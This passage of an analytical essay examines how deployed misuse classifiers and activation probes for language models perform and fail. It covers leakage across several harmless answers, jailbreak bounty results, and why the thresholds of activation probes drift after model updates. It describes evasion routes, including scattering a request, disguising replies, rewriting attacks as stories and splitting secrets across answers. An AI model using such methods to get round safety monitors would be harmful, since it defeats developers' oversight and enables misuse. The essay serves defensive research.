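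### What no reading of the text can fix

Schwarz labelled the requests based only on their wording, so a perfect reader could in principle have labelled them all correctly. But a deployed monitor gets requests from people whose purpose isn't in the text.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about malware. Twenty openly ask for help with an attack, and 600 ask for something plainly legitimate. The other 380 all ask the same ambiguous question, and five of them intend an attack. Using only the text, even a perfect monitor can catch just 20 of the 25 attackers without blocking anyone else. To catch the last five, it has to block 375 legitimate users as well. Better training data can improve a poor monitor only up to this limit.

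The ambiguous group would also grow once people learned that the monitor responds to stated purposes, because attackers could leave the purpose out or claim to be security researchers. Some of the 20 open attackers would then move into the group that the monitor can't separate. Nobody knows how large this group is in real traffic, and matched pairs can't measure it.

An operator can still choose a sensible policy for each text by averaging over the people likely to send it. If a share q of them intend harm, answering does more good than damage when

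q × damage < (1 − q) × benefit

Suppose q, the share of harmful users among those who send a given text, is 1%, and a harmful user does 50 times as much damage as a legitimate user gains. Measured in units of one legitimate user's benefit, the expected damage per request is 0.5 and the expected benefit is 0.99, so it is better to answer. If the damage is 10,000 times the benefit, the expected damage is 100 and it is better to refuse. Unlike the true label, this average over users is a function of the text, and may well be a smooth one. But in the second case, the refusal is wrong for 99% of the people who receive it.

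Anthropic's treatment of biology looks like this kind of policy. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the number of biology requests blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that many of the earlier blocks were avoidable. Anthropic may prefer to block virology requests even though most are legitimate, because a rare misuse could be so damaging.

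### Harmless answers that add up

The danger of an answer also depends on what the person already knows, including what the model has told them before. A fact that is harmless on its own can complete what someone needs to cause harm. A monitor that evaluates each answer separately can therefore classify every one correctly and still let through information it would have blocked in a single answer.

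Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring this as information leakage. Take a harmful question with a known correct answer. Let p be the probability that a person assigns to that answer before talking to the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p′ · log(p′ / p)

Going from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02. This is because the logarithm is multiplied by p′, which is small when the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

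Suppose someone is choosing among four options, and each of four answers from the model doubles the odds of the correct option. The person's confidence in that option rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and then 84%. Measured separately, no answer leaks more than about 0.2, so a filter with a limit of 0.5 per answer would allow all four, even though together they leak 1.02.

Sometimes each answer leaks nothing on its own, but the answers together reveal the secret. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One answer gives a random digit r, and another gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and r. Either answer alone is compatible with all ten possible secrets, but anyone with both can subtract r from the second answer, modulo 10, to get the secret. The leakage rises from 0 to log 10, about 2.3 nats. Limiting how much each answer leaks would not prevent this, however strict the limit.

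Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound that covers both examples. It applies to the expected leakage, averaged over the answers a model might give. If a safeguard keeps this below ε for any single question, whatever the person believed beforehand, then over k questions

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence

The last term measures how much the answers depend on each other once the secret is fixed. If the answers are independent given the secret, this term is zero and the leakage grows at most in proportion to the number of questions. In the digits example, ε is 0 and the dependence term accounts for all of the 2.3.

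Research on privacy went through a similar change. Early attempts to anonymise data removed names and other identifiers, but combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. Differential privacy instead limits how much a release can reveal, and Glukhov and colleagues want the same kind of limit for language models.

### What a limit on leakage costs

One proposed safeguard enforces such a limit by returning the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question, capped at 1. Suppose an operator allows a total leakage of 0.5 over 100 questions with independent answers, so ε, the limit per question, is 0.005. If the largest expected leakage from a question is 1, then t is 0.5%, and the user gets an answer to one question in 200 on average.

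Empty replies are equally useless to legitimate users, so the safeguard multiplies the model's expected usefulness to them by t, here 0.005. The operator could apply the safeguard only to dangerous questions, but would then need a monitor to recognise them, which the safeguard was meant to make unnecessary. The safeguard is best understood as a proof that a guarantee is possible, since few operators would accept such a large loss of usefulness.

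A second theorem covers every safeguard that keeps expected leakage below ε. It measures usefulness as the information that a legitimate user gains about their own question, and shows that this can't exceed

ε + R + S

R is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the harmful question would still be about the answer to the legitimate one. S is how much more confident the reply makes a harmful user of permissible conclusions. The limit uses the harmful question and prior beliefs that make R + S smallest.

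For a gardener asking about roses, R is large because knowing how to make a weapon doesn't help anyone work out how to prune, so the theorem allows the model to be very useful. For a vaccine researcher who needs to know exactly what makes a virus spread, R may be close to zero because the knowledge is dual-use. If so, any safeguard that keeps ε small, however well designed, must give the researcher almost no useful information, unless the reply also steers harmful users towards harmless conclusions.

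To apply these results, an operator would need a list of harmful questions and some idea of what harmful users already believe, but has only rough guesses at both. The bounds also cover only knowledge, not the ability to use it. They are more useful for showing which losses are unavoidable than for setting a threshold.

An operator would also need to connect the questions that one person asks. A monitor can keep a running total within a conversation or an account, but not across conversations that it can't link. The proof also assumes that the safeguard has no record of earlier exchanges. This problem and the ambiguous question about malware would be easier to resolve if the operator knew who was asking.

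### Access for verified users

Anthropic bases access to its most capable models partly on who the user is. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The same text can therefore get different answers depending on who sends it, which a monitor that reads only text could not achieve.

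Of the 380 people who asked the ambiguous question about malware, 375 are legitimate users and five are attackers. Suppose 250 of the legitimate users and one of the attackers pass verification. If the operator blocks everyone else, it stops four attackers and 125 legitimate users. A monitor that had only the text would have to block the question 80% of the time to stop four attackers on average, and would turn away 300 legitimate users.

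The benefit depends entirely on how good the verification is. An application can establish where someone works and what they work on, which is part of C, but it gives only indirect evidence about I. A verified employee can still misuse the model, and so can someone who gets into a verified account. The 125 in the example include students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who may have good reasons to ask but no organisation to apply through.

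Schwarz also recommends using authenticated evidence of a person's role and authorisation alongside the probe, and warns against letting either automatically override the other. A high probe score alone should not overrule trusted context, and a low score should not switch off other controls.

Safeguards can worsen a model's performance for unverified users even on unrelated work. Anthropic's previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared one set of weights, so any gap between them comes from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, and that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. The tasks were not about cybersecurity. Better data could reduce this kind of error, since the tasks are unambiguous.

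When the safeguards trigger, a fallback model takes over. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The protection a block provides therefore depends on what the fallback model can do.

### Removing the knowledge

Verified access only works while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without being monitored or applying for access. The developer's remaining option is to change the model's capabilities before releasing it.

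*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot noticed that its model of the same name was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. In October 2026, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

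Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts per task to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. Maier notes that such direct comparisons are rare, and this one shows a real but modest effect. The released model still does much better on the test than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

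As with laboratory projects, the drop in success could matter more over several steps. The failure rate on single tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so the chance of completing five such exploits in a row would fall from 61% to 35% if each succeeded independently. But someone with the weights can make many more than three attempts, and can train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out.

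The small effect makes sense if most of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is general skill at understanding and writing code. Removing texts about hacking takes away the specialised knowledge but leaves this general skill. To remove that as well, Moonshot would have had to make the model worse at programming, the same trade-off the leakage theorem describes for the vaccine researcher. Removal may work better for knowledge that has few other uses and that a model can't easily reconstruct from what it learns elsewhere.

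It also affects everyone equally, so defenders lose the same ability as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code nobody else reviews. The 9.5-point drop measures only exploit writing, so it doesn't show how much defensive work suffered.

Moonshot also argues that the model does not extend the frontier of hacking ability, because it remains behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Even if that is right, models with equal ability can pose different risks. The developer of a proprietary model can have it refuse requests, run it behind a monitor and reserve some answers for verified users. The developer can also tighten those safeguards after release, whereas Moonshot can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

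## How far do deployed classifiers and probes depend on regularity?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor every exchange, but many of the requests will differ from anything in the monitor's training data. Relying on the monitor anyway means making three assumptions:

- New harmful cases resemble the harmful cases in the training data.
- Harmless rewording changes the monitor's score only slightly.
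- One threshold suits all traffic.

The third assumption failed for simple probes on Schwarz's matched pairs. Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of more elaborate monitors for their own products, and much of the engineering went into making these assumptions hold.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate example prompts and replies for each kind. They translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreak techniques, keeping each label the same. Training on these variants teaches a classifier to give similar scores to different wordings of the same request. The second assumption therefore holds partly because of this training,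 and only for the kinds of rewording the developers included.

In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were new to it, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

That version had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the reply. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request among harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. It checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, and can stop the reply partway.

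Letting the classifier see the prompt as well as the response fixes a problem that smoothness cannot. The response "Mix the two in equal parts" is harmless after a question about salad dressing but might be dangerous after a question about chemicals, and a classifier that sees only the response can't tell these cases apart.

### A cheap screen before a stronger classifier

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the reply. For the exchanges it passes on, the system computes

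final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran this version for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers an extra check. The developers can therefore set the first threshold low, so that a harmful exchange still reaches the second stage even if its score is lower than usual. A miss is more serious because the stronger classifier never checks the exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of such cascades, that good results on a fixed test set may not carry over to real attackers if the first stage is easier to fool.

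To test each version, Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, up to $35,000 for a successful jailbreak. The testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the four systems.

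| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

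The final system clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If it were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the first system, and attempts were independent, it would still have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two systems about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the bounty rules and half of the questions.

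### Averaging over tokens

The probe in the final system reads activations from every layer and computes a score z at each token. A single token can score high by chance, for example because it is a technical term. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

They use M = 16. The invented example below uses M = 4, and the monitor flags the text if the average rises above 0.

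| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of last four | – | – | – | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 3 |

The isolated score of 6 at the third token never triggers a flag, but the run of 3s does, at the ninth token.

When the window moves forward by one token, the score zₜ enters the average and zₜ₋ₘ leaves it, so the average changes by (zₜ − zₜ₋ₘ)/M. If all scores lie between −6 and 6, a 16-token average can change by at most 12/16 = 0.75 per token. The averaging therefore makes the score smooth over tokens for any text, so this smoothness is not evidence that danger builds up gradually in real conversations.

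Averaging scores across tokens can hide danger that does not build up gradually. Suppose a harmful detail takes up two tokens that score 5 each, and every token around it scores −4. A four-token average reaches 0.5 and triggers a flag, but a 16-token average peaks at about −2.9. Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of around 16 tokens worked best and that much longer ones let more attacks through. When the system is running, they mix each new score into a moving average, so they need to store only one number.

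### Harmless openings

A conversation that opens with questions about how a class of pesticides works might continue with advice on protecting farm workers or with a request for help poisoning someone. The opening is harmless either way, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the same opening is labeled harmful in some examples and harmless in others.

If training penalised errors equally at every token, the probe would do best by giving the opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position the weight

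wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Take an exchange with just two positions, an opening with an average score of −3 and a later passage with an average score of 2. The opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the later passage 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the exchange as a whole is harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score, which makes sense because a single flag would cut off the reply.

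The weighting lets the score jump when a few words change the meaning of everything before them, but the averaging slows the jump. If the scores go from −4 to 3 and stay there, a 16-token average takes ten tokens to rise above 0. Each technique still helped on its own, and using both worked best. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. This probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

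He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace such false alarms partly to the weighting, which concentrates on the highest scores. A few biological terms can therefore decide the outcome even if the rest of the conversation is plainly harmless. They instead train on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. If one window scores 6 and the next seven score −2, the average is −1, so one high score isn't enough to flag the conversation.

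They also penalize uneven scores, but only in harmless exchanges. Extending the penalty to harmful ones usually made detection worse, because real evidence of harm can come in separate bursts, such as a request followed much later by a question about details. With both changes, the probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms, since many windows in them look suspicious.

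Probes also did better when they read the outputs of the attention or MLP blocks than when they read the residual stream. Harmfulness can therefore look more or less regular depending on which of a model's internal vectors a monitor reads.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models had to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short requests surrounded by up to about a million tokens of code. They also tested them on conversations that become malicious over several turns and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that a monitor missed and the percentage of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

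| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
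| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging over all tokens diluted the harmful request. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that look most relevant, but its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful token counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. It gets 91% of the weight (10,000/11,000) among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 1.1% among 900,000. The probe can therefore work well on every short prompt and still fail on long ones that contain the same harmful request.

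The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score instead of an average, so extra text can't dilute the signal. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens, any of which might score high by chance. If one harmless token in ten million exceeds the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time. This may be why MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts but only 0.3% of the ordinary short ones. A larger version flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

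As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and refine programs, found designs similar to MultiMax, with about the same overall error.

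Training on long prompts was an alternative to changing the design, but it cost 22 times as much. On the other tests, a better design wasn't enough, because the design determines only how a probe combines evidence from different tokens. The probe still has to learn from examples what counts as evidence. Kramár and colleagues therefore added multi-turn attacks to the training data, along with harmless conversations that resemble them, and concluded that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse data. Even so, the rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

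The results for rewritten attacks are the most direct evidence against the assumption that rewording barely changes the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a story in a single attempt, with no feedback from the monitor, and an automated check confirmed that the stories still led to harmful replies. The share of attacks missed rose from 8.6% to 42.5% for the rolling-window probe, and from 8.6% to 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which receives the text like any other prompt.

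### One threshold for all traffic

Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. At the resulting threshold, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of legitimate security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. People who work in security would therefore get roughly 10 to 16 times as many false alarms as other programmers.

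The 0.05% of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged is also an average, so it could hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If biologists sent 1% of traffic and the system flagged 3% of their requests, those flagged requests would make up only 0.03% of all traffic, and the overall rate could still be 0.05%.

The right threshold can also change over time, as users and attackers change their behaviour. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that watches for changes in the distribution of a classifier's scores. It detected artificially introduced changes in 17 of 20 tests, after about 33 steps on average. The paper also reports a test of four classifiers on 22 adversarial strings that had fooled one classifier. The scores rose in some classifiers and fell in others, so an operator who uses several monitors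 can't correct for new traffic by moving all their thresholds in the same direction.

### Curved boundaries

A linear probe can draw only a flat boundary through activation space, which may be too simple. Suppose a request is harmful when two numbers in its activation, p and q, have the same sign, and harmless when their signs differ. No flat boundary separates the two groups, but the product pq does, and a probe can compute it from two squares:

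(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build probes from such terms. They start with a linear probe and add higher powers, up to the fifth:

s(x) = b + w·x + Σ λᵣ (uᵣ·x)² + … + Σ μᵣ (vᵣ·x)⁵

where training sets the directions uᵣ and vᵣ and the coefficients λᵣ and μᵣ. The probe computes the terms in order and stops as soon as its estimate is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Easy cases therefore cost little more than they would with a linear probe.

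The gains were small. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection with many adversarial examples. The validation prompts are a random part of the training collection, while the test prompts come from a separate set.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, validation | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 98.34 | 88.86 |
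| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 97.62 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 98.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 97.18 | 84.48 |

A curved boundary improved test scores by at most 1.35 points, although it raised accuracy by up to 10% for some kinds of harmful prompt. Both kinds of probe scored about 10 points or more lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. So the shape of the boundary seems to matter much less here than whether new cases resemble the training data.

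Curved probes also lack a linear probe's guarantee that a large margin means a large safe distance. The slope of a fifth-power term grows with the fourth power of uᵣ·x, so doubling uᵣ·x makes the term 16 times as steep. As a result, no single Lipschitz constant holds everywhere for the probe.

### Training near the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), published in July by the company Astroware AI, changes the training data instead. HaloGuard is an open-weight safety classifier that reads only the prompt. Its developers wrote a constitution with 2,940 subcategories and, for every harmful one, generated matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A pair might consist of a request for help with arson and a question about how investigators recognise it.

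Of the 1.26 million training prompts, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless prompts close to the boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary requests. The developers also included both harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages, so that the classifier can't treat an unusual language as a sign of harm.

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 90.9, higher than any other open classifier tested, including those with up to 27 billion parameters. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 92.0 and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. These false-positive rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic.

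Training on matched pairs requires the classifier's score to change sharply when a few words change the purpose, and hardly at all when the topic or the language changes, so it doesn't make the classifier smoother in general. The classifier can learn this for the kinds of pair in its training data, which is why coverage matters so much. But training on matched pairs can't help when the purpose isn't in the text.

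Moving the boundary to fix one kind of error can cause others. After researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some of those requests presumably looked similar enough to the attack to fall inside the larger blocked region.

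### Monitors that make different errors

Combining monitors helps only if they fail on different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% of attacks if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. With the weights in the final system, an attack that scores −1 on the probe and 3 on the classifier gets a combined score of 0.8. A high classifier score can therefore make up for a mistakenly low probe score, but only if the probe's score was high enough to pass the exchange on.

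Google's cascade instead accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest, about 8% of cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. This works if the probe is usually right when its score is far from the threshold, but Flash never checks an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

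A third kind of monitor is the model itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so they can't show how much harm both missed. But since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, which is direct evidence that self-assessment makes different errors. It probably still shares some errors with the model's own refusals, since a request that misleads Claude into answering could also mislead it when it assesses the conversation.

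Monitors that make independent errors on ordinary cases may still miss the same attacks, because attackers search for cases that every monitor misses. Using two monitors with independent errors makes such cases rarer, so an attacker needs more attempts to find one. This offers less protection if the attacker can try many variants automatically.

### What success against red-teamers shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find for people with the testers' skills, tools and incentives. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor behaves regularly, because a monitor can have many gaps even if no single jailbreak works on all eight questions.

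Suppose a monitor lets through one harmful exchange in five, independently for each question. An attack then gets answers to more than five of the eight questions only 0.12% of the time, and to all eight about three times in a million. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, since an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on another, but the calculation shows how a monitor with a serious miss rate can still do well on this measure. Requiring several answers is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to build, but less suitable for harms where a single answer is enough.

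The result also depends on who is searching. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either. Experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers were the same in both cases, so the gaps existed throughout the bounty tests. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert success against the final version, but they don't describe an equally intensive expert search.

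A jailbreak can also succeed for reasons unrelated to how a classifier scores text. When red-teamers tested a prototype of Anthropic's first system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply as harmful.

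## Does a monitor stay accurate when the model changes?

Developers will usually want to keep using a probe after they update the model it was fitted to. But the new weights produce different activations even for the same prompts, so the probe gets inputs it was never fitted to. A safety classifier that takes only the prompt as input avoids this problem, because the prompt doesn't depend on the model.

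If an update shifts every prompt's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays largely the same, as it does under steering, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. If harmful and harmless prompts shift by different amounts, the ranking can get worse too.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan tested old probes on updated models. The probes read six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Duan applied them unchanged after 12 updates of two main kinds, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

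Quantisation lowered AUROC only slightly, with a median loss of 0.002 to 0.006 depending on the method, and only 1.9% of the 840 cases lost 0.05 or more. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median loss was 0.037, 43% of cases lost at least 0.05, and 14% ended below 0.70. QLoRA was worse, with a median loss of 0.057. According to Duan, this is because quantisation is designed to preserve what a model does, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

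The loss also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all the updates.

| Probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Cases losing at least 0.05 of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
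| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The harmfulness probes' AUROC fell by only 0.024, but at a strict threshold they caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to the reply and by 0.030 for probes applied to the prompt. The larger drop matters in practice because many deployed probes monitor the reply.

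The kind of update, the probe's task and layer, and how well the old activations separated the two classes partly predict the loss before the model is updated. For kinds of update absent from its training data, a predictor using these features produced a ranking of the losses that had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. On an unfamiliar model, it was barely better than the averages (0.67 against 0.64). A developer could use it to decide which probes to check first, but would still need to check the others.

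### Moving the activations back

Duan's least demanding repair needs no labels. The developer runs some prompts through both versions of the model, fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the corresponding old activation, and gives the old probe Ax instead of x. In a test of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

A probe counted as "repaired" if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. The harmfulness probes far exceeded it, reaching 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. New probes trained on the updated models also recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information to different directions without destroying it.

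### The threshold can fail on its own

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can pass Duan's test and still flag far too many or too few prompts. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged after the update.

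In 10 of the 18 cases the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, but no other case had a larger change in AUROC. None of the 18 would have counted as degraded by Duan's criteria.

The one fall, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, is more worrying. The share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC dropped only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would have seen fewer false alarms and might have mistaken that for an improvement.

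A simple calculation gives almost the same numbers. Suppose the probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless prompts and at 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the ranking is unchanged, but the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts and flags 0.04% of harmless ones. If the update instead raises every score by 1.3, the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts.

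Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases using the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and in 73% using the new mean alone.

The fix is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In Shire and Kim's nine tests, this returned the false-positive rate to within about 2% of its target. Moving the activations back preserved the ranking but restored the false-positive rate less reliably. With one kind of map, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another, in 13. A developer who uses Duan's repair therefore still has to reset the threshold.

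AUROC held up well here even though many of these updates were much heavier than Duan's. Shire and Kim read each model at the layer where the probe worked best and averaged over tokens, whereas Duan used a fixed set of layers and only the last token. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. Choosing the layer well and averaging over tokens may help a probe stay accurate when the model changes, but neither paper compared the two designs directly.

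### A direction can rotate without breaking the probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the distance the harmfulness direction has moved is a poor guide to whether a probe is still accurate, so measuring it can't replace these tests. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to chat versions and to reasoning models trained on another model's output. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

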